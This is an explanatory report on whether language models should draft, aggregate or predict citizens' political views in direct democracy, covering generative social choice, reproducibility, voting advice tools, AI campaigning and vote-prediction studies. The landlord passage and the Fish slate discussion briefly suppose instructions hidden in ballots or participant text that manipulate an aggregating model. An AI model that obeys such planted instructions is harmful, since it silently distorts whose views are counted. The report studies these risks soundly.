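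Fish and colleagues tried the method in August 2024, using the model GPT-4o. They asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion and produced five statements from their answers. Three clearly supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate the statements, and matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

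The new method did only a little better than a simpler one, in which the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five representative statements. With the simpler method, 78 of 100 people gave one of the top two ratings, six fewer than with the new method. That difference could easily be chance. The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better off with a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the new method's slate and nine for the simpler method's, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. On this topic, a plain request to the model already worked well.

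The guarantee also depends on accurate predictions. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proved that if predicted ratings can be off by one point in either direction, a group may get statements up to two points worse than it could otherwise claim, even if the model finds the best statement every time. No method can guarantee a smaller loss. In the abortion study, the predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, so some errors were probably larger than one point. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that models predict preferences poorly on contested topics, where a representative slate would be most valuable.

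Boehmer and colleagues also allocate words, rather than statements, in proportion to support. A view held by nine people in ten gets nine-tenths of the text, so readers won't mistake a small minority for half of the public. Their method did better than simpler ones on patients' drug reviews and on comments from 41 people in a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, but GPT-4o scored the results in place of the patients and commenters. Gudiño-Rosero also used simulated judges, AI agents based on lawmakers' records, to compare AI-written statements with party press releases on 12 Swiss popular votes. Such tests are quick, but they won't reveal a mistake about people's views if the model that writes the statements and the model that judges them both make it.

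### From common ground to a binding decision

Most of these researchers do not propose that a model's text should become law. Tessler and colleagues describe common ground as shared information that can inform later proposals, and the follow-up essay states that their system is "not intended to produce binding policies on its own". The abortion slate could not be a law because its statements contradict each other, but it shows a legislature which positions people hold and roughly how common they are. The free-form ballot's author, however, wants the combined views to shape legislation directly.

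Turning a general statement into a law involves choices that people's opinions may not settle. In the UK assembly, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. But a law would have to specify which offences should carry shorter sentences, what should happen to people already in prison, and how much to spend on supervising those released. The official or model that wrote the law would make these decisions. The law would also apply to millions of people who had never seen the statement.

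Citizens could approve the finished text in a referendum. They could first comment on a draft while it can still change, rather than only accept or reject a fixed text, as voters do in California. A model could propose revisions that answer their criticisms, and the electorate would then vote on the final version. Voters would still make the decision and would probably have a better measure to vote on. This seems to be the most useful role for aggregation in direct democracy, although none of the experiments tested it with a real ballot measure.

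Fish and colleagues suggest a similar check on slates when the stakes are high, partly because participants might write text designed to manipulate the model. People would vote on the slate and on statements by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a group large enough to deserve better representation. Otherwise, they could run the process again or choose a slate from the statements people had written and voted on. The model would not make the final decision, but participants would have to do some of the reading and voting that it was supposed to save them.

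## The view that models should inform voters and stay out of the decision

If participants vote on a slate before it is adopted, people still make the final decision. Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali go further in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, first titled *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), and argue for keeping language models out of formal decisions altogether. They would use the models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information and argue before voting.

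### Six values and four uses

Lazar and Manuali judge the uses of LLMs by six democratic values.

| Value | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Equality | Citizens have an equal say in decisions |
| Authorisation | Those who use public power have the people's permission |
| Participation | Citizens take part in governing themselves |
| Conciliation | People with opposed interests can settle their disputes |
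| Transformation | People can change their views by reasoning with others |
| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on what many people know |

The same use of a model can serve one value and harm another. Summarising serves collective intelligence, but it can already involve making part of the decision. Aggregation goes further, because the model's text replaces a vote. A model that represents a citizen may predict her choice correctly, but that doesn't mean she has given permission, and she has taken no part in the decision. Facilitation could help people rethink their views, although the chatbot in Democratic Fine-Tuning interviewed participants one at a time, so nobody had to answer someone who disagreed.

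Lazar and Manuali reach a mixed verdict. They oppose using language models to automate parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or to replace the fair and transparent procedures people need to settle conflicts.

### Why losers accept a result

The central argument is about the people who lose:

1. People whose interests conflict need a procedure whose losers have reason to accept the result.
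2. To give them that reason, the procedure must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge.
3. Nobody can reproduce or inspect the way an LLM arrives at its output, as they can with a count.
4. An LLM should therefore not make the decision.

A landlord who loses a vote on rent control by 5.1 million to 4.9 million may think the majority is wrong, but she knows the rule, and her side can watch the count and ask for a recount. If the state instead had a model read ten million free-form ballots, and the output was that Californians favour rent control, she couldn't tell whether her ballot had the same weight as a tenant's, whether the model was biased towards rent control from the start, or whether somebody had hidden an instruction to the model in the ballots.

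One reply is that a good enough outcome is a reason to accept it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, agree that outcomes matter to some extent, but they ask who is qualified to resist a system that people obey because they think it wiser than they are. People on the losing side need less reassurance when little is at stake. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, is wary of using LLMs in important decisions but makes an exception for frequent, minor ones. A library could probably let a model set its summer opening hours from readers' comments.

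The demand for simplicity is harder to defend. Revel and Pénigaud want the rules to be evident to everyone, and want everyone to know that they are. A count of yes and no votes meets this standard, but the Schulze method doesn't, because few voters could work through it. Yet anyone with the rankings and a short program can compute the same winner. Lazar and Manuali themselves accept that a voting rule from social choice theory at least lets people see the function that turns their preferences into the outcome. So it seems enough if people the losers trust can check the result.

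A checkable method can still misrepresent people. Most participants in a large Polis conversation see only some of the statements, and Grossi points out that the software fills the gaps with the average vote on each statement. If most of those who saw a statement agreed with it, the map treats someone who never saw it as leaning the same way. But critics were able to find this flaw because the method is public.

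### Can anyone check a model's output?

When Lazar and Manuali wrote in 2024, the same model could give different answers to the same request, even with its deliberate randomness switched off. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits, for example, gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, because it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The tiny difference that results can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too.

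Engineers have since shown that they can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, though the first version of its method cut throughput by about 61.5%. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, built a server with a formal proof that its results don't depend on what else it is processing. In 5,488 comparisons across seven models, the numbers from which the server picks each next word matched to the last bit. The deterministic modes of two widely used servers failed some of the same comparisons on one of the models, so an election office could not assume that a setting called "deterministic" removes the variation.

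Others could repeat an LLM's computation if they had the model, the exact settings and the same kind of hardware, since the operator carries out that computation every time it answers a request. Grossi's claim in May 2026 that nobody can feasibly replicate it, because it involves trillions of parameters, is therefore too strong. An electoral authority could publish the model and settings, and a university or a political party could then run the ballots again. This would cost far more than watching a count, and it would be impossible if a company kept its model secret.

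Running the model again could confirm that it produced this text from these ballots, but the landlord still wouldn't know why her objection is missing. Qin and colleagues note that a system can be deterministic and still produce the wrong output. Asking the model for its reasons helps little because, as Revel and Pénigaud warn, LLMs can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. Auditors could learn more by changing the input, for instance by swapping the two sides in a copy of the ballots and checking whether the conclusion swaps too. This may reveal a bias, but not its source. The third premise therefore still holds for inspection but no longer for reproduction.

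Existing institutions are also opaque. Legislators make deals in private, and nobody can directly observe how a judge reasons. Revel and Pénigaud concede that people lie and rationalise, but answer that officials can be liable for what they do and that their principles mean something to them. A model has nothing at stake and can't answer for its choices. This is a good reason to require a named official to adopt and publicly defend any text that a model writes. It is a weaker reason to ban the model from drafting, because officials already sign documents that their staff wrote.

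### What counts as deciding

Lazar and Manuali's argument is strongest against a system in which a model's text becomes the decision. It has less force against AI delegates if their votes are then counted in the ordinary way, because the landlord can check the total. She can't see how each agent arrived at its vote, but she can't see why her neighbours voted as they did either. She can still object that thousands of the votes may share one model's bias, and that owners may not know how their agents voted. A recount would fix neither problem. If every owner reads a recommendation and marks her own ballot, she knows how she voted, and the shared bias is less of a concern. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that vote by default.

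Citizens could also ratify what a model drafts, but Lazar and Manuali doubt that this is enough. They expect people to be more critical of a model's statements when the stakes are higher than in the abortion study. Participants might also have preferred a different slate.

The same worry applies to a referendum on a model's draft. If three versions of a housing law would each beat the current law in a yes-or-no vote, whoever chooses the version on the ballot chooses the law, even if the votes are counted honestly. The sponsors of a California initiative already have this power, but voters can find out who they are and what they want. Switzerland partly remedies the problem by letting its parliament put a counter-proposal on the same ballot as an initiative and asking voters which should prevail if both pass. A public vote on a model's draft would be easier to defend if opponents could also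 put a rival text on the ballot.

### The good of taking part

Lazar and Manuali also object that taking part in collective decisions is good in itself, and that a citizen loses this good when an agent votes for her. The objection would hold even if agents never made a mistake and everyone could inspect them.

Revel and Pénigaud see a similar loss when a model combines opinions. They compare this process with citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public meets to discuss an issue, sometimes on weekends over nine months. The members form bonds and come to regard the proposals as their own. People who type their views into a system separately may get a sensible joint statement, but they never become a group that can take responsibility for it.

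How much a citizen loses by delegating decisions to an agent depends on what she would have done otherwise. Typically only 8% to 13% of the people invited to a citizens' assembly accept, so most citizens wouldn't have taken part in one anyway. Someone who studies three of California's fourteen measures for 2026 and delegates the other eleven arguably participates more than someone who guesses at all fourteen. People lose more if they would have read and argued about a measure but stop because an agent is available.

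Delegation could also weaken the motive for voting. In Riker and Ordeshook's formula, an agent reduces C, the cost of voting, but it may also reduce D, the sense of having done one's duty, if people don't feel it when software votes for them. The agent would still vote, but its owner might have even less reason to supervise it.

### What models could do instead

Lazar and Manuali propose that models should help people to find, translate and explain political information. Mistakes matter less here than in a vote count, because voters can consult another source before they decide. Grossi is cautious about LLMs, but thinks automatic translation could be extremely useful when people who speak different languages deliberate together. The Swiss authorities already publish information on federal votes in four languages, but a citizen who reads Portuguese or Albanian more easily would benefit from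 a translation.

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, describes a chatbot close to what supporters of this view have in mind. The chatbot answered questions about three measures on California's 2024 ballot, without asking for the voter's opinions or recommending a vote. For each question, the software retrieved relevant passages from the official voter guide and gave them to the model, which was supposed to answer from these alone. The researchers randomly assigned 1,463 Californians to the chatbot or a digital version of the guide. The chatbot's users did better on detailed questions, and it had no clear effect on how people voted. These results don't show how accurate chatbots are without that restriction to the guide.

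Some tools do more than explain ballot measures. CivicChats, a platform described in the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, is also meant to challenge voters' political views. This may help transform those views, but the developers must choose which ones to challenge and how strongly. Voters who preferred a recommendation could get one from software long before LLMs.

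### How a voting advice application computes a match

A voting advice application compares a voter's answers to policy questions with the positions of parties or candidates, and usually ranks them by how close they are. More than half of voters used one before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and about a fifth in Germany and Switzerland, according to Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*

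A simple application records agreement as 1, a neutral answer as 0 and disagreement as −1. It takes the difference between the voter's answer and the party's on each issue, ignoring the sign, multiplies it by the weight of the issue, and adds up the results:

distance = w₁|x₁ − p₁| + w₂|x₂ − p₂| + w₃|x₃ − p₃|

Here x is the voter's answer, p is the party's and w is the weight. The party with the smallest distance is the best match.

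| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Distance with equal weights | Distance with issue 3 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 1 | −1 | 0 | | |
| Party A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Party B | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Party B is closer at first because it differs from the voter only on issue 3, where she is neutral and the party takes a side. Tripling the weight of that issue makes party A the better match, even though it opposes her outright on issue 2.

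Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by the federal agency Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, applies the same idea in reverse. The agency's *Rechenmodell* (2022) gives a party two points for the same answer as the voter, one if only one of them is neutral, and none for opposite answers. Voters can double the weight of a thesis or skip it. In the example above, party B would lead by five points to four, and doubling issue 3 would produce a tie at six. In the agency's example, the user skips two of 38 theses and doubles seven, so the maximum is 36 × 2 + 7 × 2 = 86 points. The closest party gets 54 of them, a match of 62.8%.

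Other rules are just as reasonable and can produce a different winner. Suppose one party agrees with a voter on three issues and opposes her on two, while another agrees on two and is neutral on three. The first has more exact agreements, but the second is closer if a neutral position counts as one point of distance and an opposed position as two, since its total is three points rather than four. *The design effects of voting advice applications* (Louwerse and Rosema, 2014) found that most users of the Dutch application StemWijzer would have received different advice under another method of matching. A match also leaves out whatever the questions don't cover, such as whether a party is competent or keeps its promises.

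An LLM can do the same job without a fixed rule. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the opinions of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each issue mattered to them. For just under 70% of the voters, it recommended the same party as a weighted-distance formula that used experts' estimates of the parties' positions. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, against about 20% for the formula, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing party Die Linke. The paper offers only possible explanations for these differences. The formula isn't neutral either, since people chose the issues and estimated the parties' positions, but a critic can change one of those choices and recalculate the result.

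A tool that uses a published formula to advise voters leaves the vote to them but still influences their decision. In experiments during the UK's 2024 general election, Germann and colleagues found that people's party preferences moved towards the advice they received, and that the advice affected the choices of undecided voters.

### Matching a voter to a measure

Voters in a referendum choose between yes and no, not between parties, but an application could still find the party closest to a voter and pass on its recommendation. Swiss parties issue official recommendations before federal votes, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) uses those of six parties on 48 votes as a benchmark for the political leanings of LLMs. However, a voter who usually agrees with a party may disagree with it on a particular measure, and being free to do so is much of the reason for voting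 on issues separately.

The other solution is to ask voters about the considerations behind the measure. Proposition 33 in California in 2024 would have let cities extend rent control to newer buildings and single-family homes. Suppose an application asks whether tenants need more protection, whether cities should set their own housing rules, and whether rent control discourages building. It counts agreement with each of the first two as a point for yes and agreement with the third as a point for no. A voter who agrees with all three gets a yes by two points to one. Suppose the application's developer then adds two statements, that rent control makes landlords neglect repairs and that it reduces the number of rental homes. If the voter agrees with both, her result changes to a no by three points to two, even though her opinions have not changed.

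When a tool matches voters to parties, the parties can state their own positions on its list of theses, but for a ballot measure the developer must decide which answers count towards yes. The developer could ask both campaigns to approve the statements and the scoring, though they would have good reason to dispute them. A tool that explains the considerations without adding them up avoids that dispute and leaves voters to weigh them.

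## The view that AI will make direct democracy worse

Campaigners can use language models to write ballot measures, qualify them for the ballot and win support for them. David Altman, a political scientist in Chile who has written two books on direct democracy, expects this to produce more popular votes, and worse ones, unless governments step in. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) deals mainly with citizens' initiatives and with referendums that citizens call to overturn a law.

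### A safety valve that works under conditions

Altman thinks votes of this kind can act as a "safety valve". People who feel that parliament ignores them can force a decision between elections, which may prevent unrest or a slide away from democracy. But for this to work, voters must hear competing arguments in a shared debate and trust the institutions that run the vote. Unions, charities and community groups must also be strong enough to stop elites or populists from capturing the process.

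Altman's evidence for the safety valve comes largely from his own research, including a forthcoming article and an unpublished manuscript. *Citizens' initiatives in Europe* (Moeckli, 2026) provides some independent support. It reports that Swiss cantons with stronger direct-democratic rights tend to have higher trust in political institutions, but cantons differ in many other ways, so the rights may not be the cause. Moeckli adds that the benefit is limited to votes that citizens start, and that referendums called by governments tend to polarise people and damage trust.

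### What AI makes cheaper

Launching an initiative used to require money and patience, which limited the number of proposals. Altman argues that AI reduces the need for both at every stage.

The sponsors of an initiative have to draft a text that will survive a court challenge, which usually takes lawyers. Altman thinks one person with a chatbot subscription could now ask for an initiative limiting asylum applications to 10,000 a year and get a sound draft in seconds.

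Campaigners then have to collect signatures. Software could use voter rolls, purchase records and social media activity to pick out likely supporters, and send volunteers to the right streets at the right time. Thousands of fake profiles could also make the campaign look popular, and real people might join as a result.

During the campaign, each voter could receive a different message. A retired person worried about her pension might see a video about the cost of immigration, while a young environmentalist might see one about overpopulation. Altman objects that such messages may persuade people and that opponents can't answer arguments they never see.

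AI would reduce the work of drafting an initiative more than the work of collecting signatures. Drafting could become almost free, although Altman cites no test of how AI-written initiatives fare in court. Signatures still have to come from people. Suppose a campaign needs 100,000 of them, its volunteers spend two minutes with each person they approach, and one person in ten signs. The volunteers need about 33,300 hours. If better targeting means that one in four signs, they need about 13,300 hours, which is still far more than one person with a chatbot could manage.

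Cheaper drafting also helps groups that could never afford lawyers. The old costs kept out their proposals, good or bad. Unlike a landlords' association, a tenants' group often couldn't pay for a well-drafted measure on rents. Altman acknowledges that AI may narrow this gap, but he expects rich interest groups to gain most because they are best able to imitate popular support.

He could be right about campaigning even if AI makes drafting fairer. Once a text is good enough to withstand a legal challenge, spending more on lawyers adds little, so cheaper drafting lets poorer groups catch up. In a campaign, however, what matters is how much each side can spend relative to the other. If messages become ten times cheaper for both sides, the side with ten times the money can still send ten times as many as its opponent.

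### Testing the case against real votes

Altman opens with a fictional story set in 2029. A hidden network uses AI to write an initiative for mass deportations in a large European country, collect the signatures within days and fill the internet with invented supporters. The measure passes with 58% of the vote, and riots and a constitutional crisis follow. The story illustrates how these stages could fit together, but it isn't evidence of how likely they are.

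Switzerland held a real vote on a similar subject in June 2026, when the right-wing Swiss People's Party proposed to cap the population at ten million. According to Burtscher (2026), in *Kommentar*, 55% of voters rejected the cap. Swissinfo's *Why voter turnout is so low in Switzerland* reports turnout of 58.9%, well above the usual level. Campaigners already had access to capable language models, but the vote is weak evidence against Altman. One vote could have gone either way, and Switzerland has the active civil society and long experience of referendums that he considers necessary.

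Altman also claims that AI interference explains recent electoral shocks. His best-known example is a faked recording of a liberal candidate discussing vote-rigging, which circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election. He calls the contest "razor-thin", but the winning party finished about five percentage points ahead of the liberals. The recording would have decided which party came first only if it moved about one voter in forty from the liberals to the winning party. He also points to the unprecedented scale of AI-generated content in India's 2024 election, but we can't tell from the scale whether the content changed any votes.

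The two referendums on his list are even weaker examples. He writes that there were "similar dynamics" in the 2016 Brexit vote and Chile's 2022 vote on a new constitution, but his sources are a British parliamentary report on disinformation and a Chilean podcast about complaints of disinformation that the authorities never investigated. Both votes took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In Chile the draft constitution lost by 62% to 38%, so false claims would have had to change many votes to reverse the result.

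Altman's examples of rushed votes have little to do with AI or with citizens' initiatives. In 2024, Qatar's rulers called a referendum on abolishing elections to the country's legislative council and allowed only a few weeks before the vote, in which 90.6% voted in favour. In 2025, Hungary's government called a non-binding vote on Ukraine joining the European Union about as quickly, and used it to justify opposing Ukraine's membership. Leemann (2016), in *Is direct democracy effective?*, argues that landmark votes such as the Brexit referendum may be the least typical and worst examples of direct democracy, and that it works better when citizens can start the process.

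If Altman is right about drafting and signatures, initiatives should become more frequent. They already have in Europe, but Moeckli describes a rise over several decades and links it to declining trust in parliaments. A higher count in 2025 or 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of AI's effect. A sudden increase in proposals from people without the support of an organisation or lawyers would be better evidence, especially if officials also rejected fewer drafts for legal mistakes.

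Even if AI helps people draft more initiatives, the number that reach a vote may not rise. Hungary has strict rules on what an initiative may propose, and Moeckli lists the National Election Commission, the supreme court and the Constitutional Court as the bodies that check initiatives. An AI-written text that avoids amateur errors could still fail because its subject is not allowed.

Where the rules are looser, the number of proposals can become a problem even without fake supporters. Austrians can sign a *Volksbegehren*, a petition that parliament must consider if it gets enough signatures but that doesn't lead to a popular vote. There are now so many that people hardly discuss them, according to Kurier's *Forderungen werden seltener diskutiert* (2026). Making petitions easier to draft could worsen this even if every sponsor were sincere, because people would have no more time to debate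 them.

### Two futures and the safeguards between them

Altman contrasts two ways AI could change direct democracy. In a "permanent plebiscite", decisions go continually to the public for an immediate reaction, with no institutions to slow them down or balance them. In "augmented deliberation", AI helps people reason about a measure before they vote. Despite the similar name, Hidalgo's augmented democracy is almost the opposite of augmented deliberation, because millions of AI delegates voting unsupervised every day would be close to a permanent plebiscite.

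He thinks the choice between the two is political, and he proposes several safeguards. He wants institutions to do most of the checking, because voters are already short of time.

The law would require AI-generated political content to carry a watermark that software can read, and platforms would have to show a label. This would expose campaigns that use mainstream tools and don't remove the watermark. Altman admits that some models can already erase such marks. A label also doesn't show whether a message is true. If a tenants' group used a chatbot to correct the grammar in a message, that message could get the same label as a faked video.

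**A compulsory delay** would set a fixed period for moderated public debate between an initiative's qualification and the vote. Public anger might subside in that time, and opponents could organise. In Switzerland, where years can pass before a vote, the 2029 story could not happen within weeks. But a delay would not stop a faked recording that appears two days before the vote, or a campaign that keeps its invented supporters active throughout.

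Liability for faked grassroots campaigns would impose heavy penalties on people who pay for or run networks of fake supporters. This could deter a domestic company with assets and a reputation to lose. It would be less effective against a foreign government or an anonymous group, because prosecutors would have to identify those responsible and then bring them to court. Altman himself worries that laws change too slowly, and notes that Chile didn't add phishing to its 1993 cybercrime law until 2022.

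Altman's proposed public-interest platform would give charities and journalists free AI tools for checking claims and summarising measures, with public or independent funding. This would reduce the advantage of rich campaigns, though only among voters who see the results. The proposal is also in tension with his complaint that simple AI summaries create a "mirage of public understanding", since the platform would provide plain-language summaries too. A trustworthy publisher could make the summaries more accurate, but readers might still think they understand more than they do.

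Independent bodies would audit the AI systems that campaigns and public agencies use. An auditor could discover that an official chatbot favours one side, but could not inspect a system that nobody has disclosed. Altman also wants platforms to ask people, before they share an unverified claim about a measure, whether they would like to see the arguments on both sides. This could slow the spread of rumours by people who share them carelessly, but would have little effect on the people who make them up.

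None of these would do much to limit the number of initiatives, although Altman warns of a "torrent of proposals". Governments could raise the signature requirement, but this would bring back a cost that well-funded groups can pay most easily. Capping the number of measures per ballot and holding the rest for a later vote would protect voters' time without favouring wealthy sponsors.

### Do voters know enough to decide?

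Even if the safeguards worked and everyone had an accurate explanation of every measure, there would remain an older objection that most people are not competent to decide policy. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that citizens reason less carefully about politics than about their own affairs because they don't feel responsible for the outcome. His claim goes further than rational ignorance, which explains why a sensible person might not study a measure. Schumpeter thought people would judge badly even with plenty of information.

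The best-known recent version comes from the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that most people pay little attention to politics, choose a party mainly because of their social identity and loyalties, and then adopt many of its views. If so, a referendum partly measures what parties have told their supporters to think. Voters can also reject useful policies they misunderstand. In one of the book's examples, many American towns voted against adding fluoride to their drinking water, even though dentists recommended it to prevent tooth decay.

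Readers of *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, the essay that proposed the free-form ballot, raised the same objection. One commenter compared citizens to restaurant customers, who can tell whether a meal is good but shouldn't give the cook a recipe. On this view, people should judge governments by their results, as they do in elections. The commenter acknowledged that results can be hard to judge, since tasty food can be unhealthy and today's economy may be the result of an earlier government's decisions. Achen and Bartels are equally sceptical of voters' ability to judge results. Their argument therefore counts against elections as well, so it doesn't by itself show that referendums are worse.

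Voters can make up for a lack of knowledge by following someone they trust. Kläy, Eichenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Makers as Decision-Shapers*, studied whether Swiss voters follow their elected representatives, using close elections between two candidates who disagreed about a proposal that later went to a popular vote. Chance largely decides who wins a close election, so a difference in the later vote is probably due to the winner's position. Their evidence suggests that representatives influence how citizens vote.

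This could be a sensible shortcut, since a voter who shares her representative's values may get the right answer with little effort. Achen and Bartels would also predict this behavior. We can't tell from the result which explanation is right, because voters adopt a politician's view in both.

### How closely Swiss policy matches public opinion

The Swiss research that O'Sullivan reported in June 2026 is about whether policy matches what citizens want. Manuel Wagner, a political scientist in Vienna, described its method and results in a working paper, *Unequal Representation and Direct Democracy* (2021). He collected 399 survey questions, nearly all from 1987 to 2017, about specific changes to national policy, such as joining NATO or abolishing compulsory military service. He checked whether each change became policy within four years.

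Only 10% of the changes became policy, but public support made a large difference. A change that 20% of people supported had a 0.7% chance, and one that 80% supported had a 36% chance. Changes that most people opposed hardly ever happened, perhaps because Swiss citizens can overturn laws in a referendum.

Wagner then compared income groups, using the 277 questions for which he had income data. Rich and poor people usually agreed, and their support for a change differed by nine percentage points on average. Where they disagreed, the rich had far more influence. A change that 80% of the rich supported had almost an 80% chance of becoming policy, holding the views of middle-income people constant. Greater support among middle-income people did not raise the chance when the views of the rich were held constant. Studies of countries without strong direct democracy, including Germany and the Netherlands,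 had found a similar bias.

Direct democracy did affect which issues reached the political agenda. Wagner looked at whether a government bill or a citizens' initiative first addressed each proposed change. The table gives the estimated chance of each within four years.

| Who supports the change more | Government bill first | Citizens' initiative first |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income people, by 10 points | 1% | 14% |
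| High-income people, by 10 points | 18% | 4% |

Initiatives therefore raised issues that mattered to middle-income voters and that the government tended to leave alone. This is a narrower claim than saying that popular votes match citizens' wishes better than parliament does. For the broader claim, Wagner cites a 2015 study by Reto Wüest and Anouk Lloren, which compared parliament's decisions with popular votes on the same issues and found the popular votes closer to what middle-income voters wanted. But the study left out laws that nobody had challenged, and those were probably the ones where parliament and the public agreed.

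Other studies find that the effect of direct democracy depends on the circumstances. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) found that it does most to align policy with voters' wishes where politicians and voters disagree most. Patrick Flavin's 2015 study of US states found that having initiatives made no difference to the influence of the rich, but that political influence was more equal in states that used them more often. This counts against Altman's expectation that more frequent votes will be worse ones, though Flavin's data predate the use of language models in campaigns.

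A close match between policy and opinion does not rebut Achen and Bartels's argument. If voters are wrong about fluoride, a system that follows their wishes will harm their teeth. The Swiss results are better evidence against the claims that initiatives serve only the rich, or that parliament already puts the public's concerns on the agenda.

Wagner found that middle-income voters influenced which issues came up but not which policies passed. He suggests that one reason is the timing of his surveys, which recorded opinions before an issue reached the agenda. Many people may have changed their minds later, as less informed voters learned more during the campaign. Rich groups may also spend money on campaigns against proposals they dislike. Under either explanation, the campaign has a large effect on the outcome, and Altman expects AI to do the most damage at this stage.

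## Can a model predict how a citizen would vote?

An AI delegate that votes without asking its owner has to predict what the owner would choose. Hidalgo and two colleagues ran an early test of whether language models can do this. Other researchers have since run tests with newer models, in other countries and with much more information about each person.

### The Brazilian experiment

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers two policy proposals at a time and asked which they preferred. A volunteer might choose between investing in clean energy and strengthening a programme of subsidised pharmacies. The 67 proposals came mostly from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*,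 analysed 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people (about 33 each).

The researchers split the participants at random into two halves. For each choice made by someone in the first half, they wrote a short text that gave the person's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, the two proposals, and the person's answer. They then fine-tuned six language models on these texts, meaning they trained the existing models further. For people in the second half, each model received only the description and the two proposals and had to predict the answer. Two people with the same description therefore got the same prediction for the same pair of proposals. A real AI delegate would have far more information about its owner.

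LLaMA-2 picked the right proposal 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, and Mistral and Falcon about 69%. Random guessing would be right half of the time. An agent that predicted yes-or-no votes with LLaMA-2's accuracy would get about three of the fourteen propositions on California's 2026 ballot wrong.

The researchers also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people back everything in their own side's programme. They made 24 comparisons, one for each combination of model, voter's side and programme that the chosen proposal came from. The models were more accurate in 21, and in the other three, liberals had chosen one of Bolsonaro's proposals. When liberals chose one of Lula's proposals, for example, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate,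 where the bundle rule cannot be applied. This supports Hidalgo's claim that an agent could follow a voter's views more closely than a party does.

All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for college-educated people than for others, even after the researchers retrained them on equal numbers of people from each group. Some models also changed more than 30% of their predictions when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

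### From individual choices to a group's priorities

Gudiño and colleagues then asked whether predictions could help estimate what the whole group wanted. They measured a proposal's popularity by its win rate:

win rate = times people chose it ÷ times it appeared in a pair

A proposal that people chose in 60 of its 80 appearances has a win rate of 75%. The researchers calculated win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, and compared them with the win rates from all 267. They measured the fit with R², the square of the correlation, which is 100% when the two sets of win rates have a perfect linear relationship and 0% when they have none.

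The researchers fine-tuned models on the answers of 13 people, then used the models to predict the choices of about 50 others from their descriptions. The 13 people's answers alone gave an R² of about 30%, and adding the predictions raised it to about 75%. With real answers from a quarter of the participants, predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points, so they helped most when few people had answered. Predictions with GPT-3.5 helped even more when they drew on some of a participant's own choices, which is closer to how an AI delegate would work.

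A high R² shows that the win rates have roughly the right pattern, but their levels may be wrong. If a model moved every win rate halfway towards 50%, R² would stay the same. Levels matter in a referendum, where a measure needs more than half the votes. The choices between pairs also show people's priorities, and somebody who prefers the pharmacies to clean energy might vote for both.

The sample was a small group of 267 volunteers, with more liberals than conservatives. The researchers treated this group as their whole population and made no claim about Brazilians in general. All of the models are now old, and the researchers wrote that LLMs were not ready for use in a full system of augmented democracy.

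### Newer models and simpler rules

Newer models have not always done better. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families on 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians. The Brazilians had chosen among the same 67 proposals. The models received only each person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale, and had no extra training on other participants' answers. Their predictions matched the person's actual choice 51% to 57% of the time in Chile, 57% to 64% in Brazil and 65% to 69% in France.

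The missing training may explain why these scores are lower than in the earlier Brazilian study. In the Chilean data, a rule that always predicted the more popular of the two proposals was right 67.9% of the time on each person's last two choices, while the language models were right 53% to 61% of the time. The rule had an advantage because it used participants' earlier answers to find out which proposals were popular. Adding people's personal characteristics raised its accuracy only to 68.7%. The fine-tuned models in the earlier study may therefore have learned mainly which proposals were popular, which the bundle rule ignores.

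Small changes to the input had large effects. Swapping the two proposals changed 12% to 31% of the models' choices. In Chile, the input gave a person's politics as a number from 1 to 10 without indicating which end was left, and one model, Qwen3-32B, tended to reverse what the left and the right preferred. When the researchers added a few words labeling the ends of the scale, the model changed 28% of its choices and mostly got the direction right. A developer's careless omission could therefore affect many votes at once.

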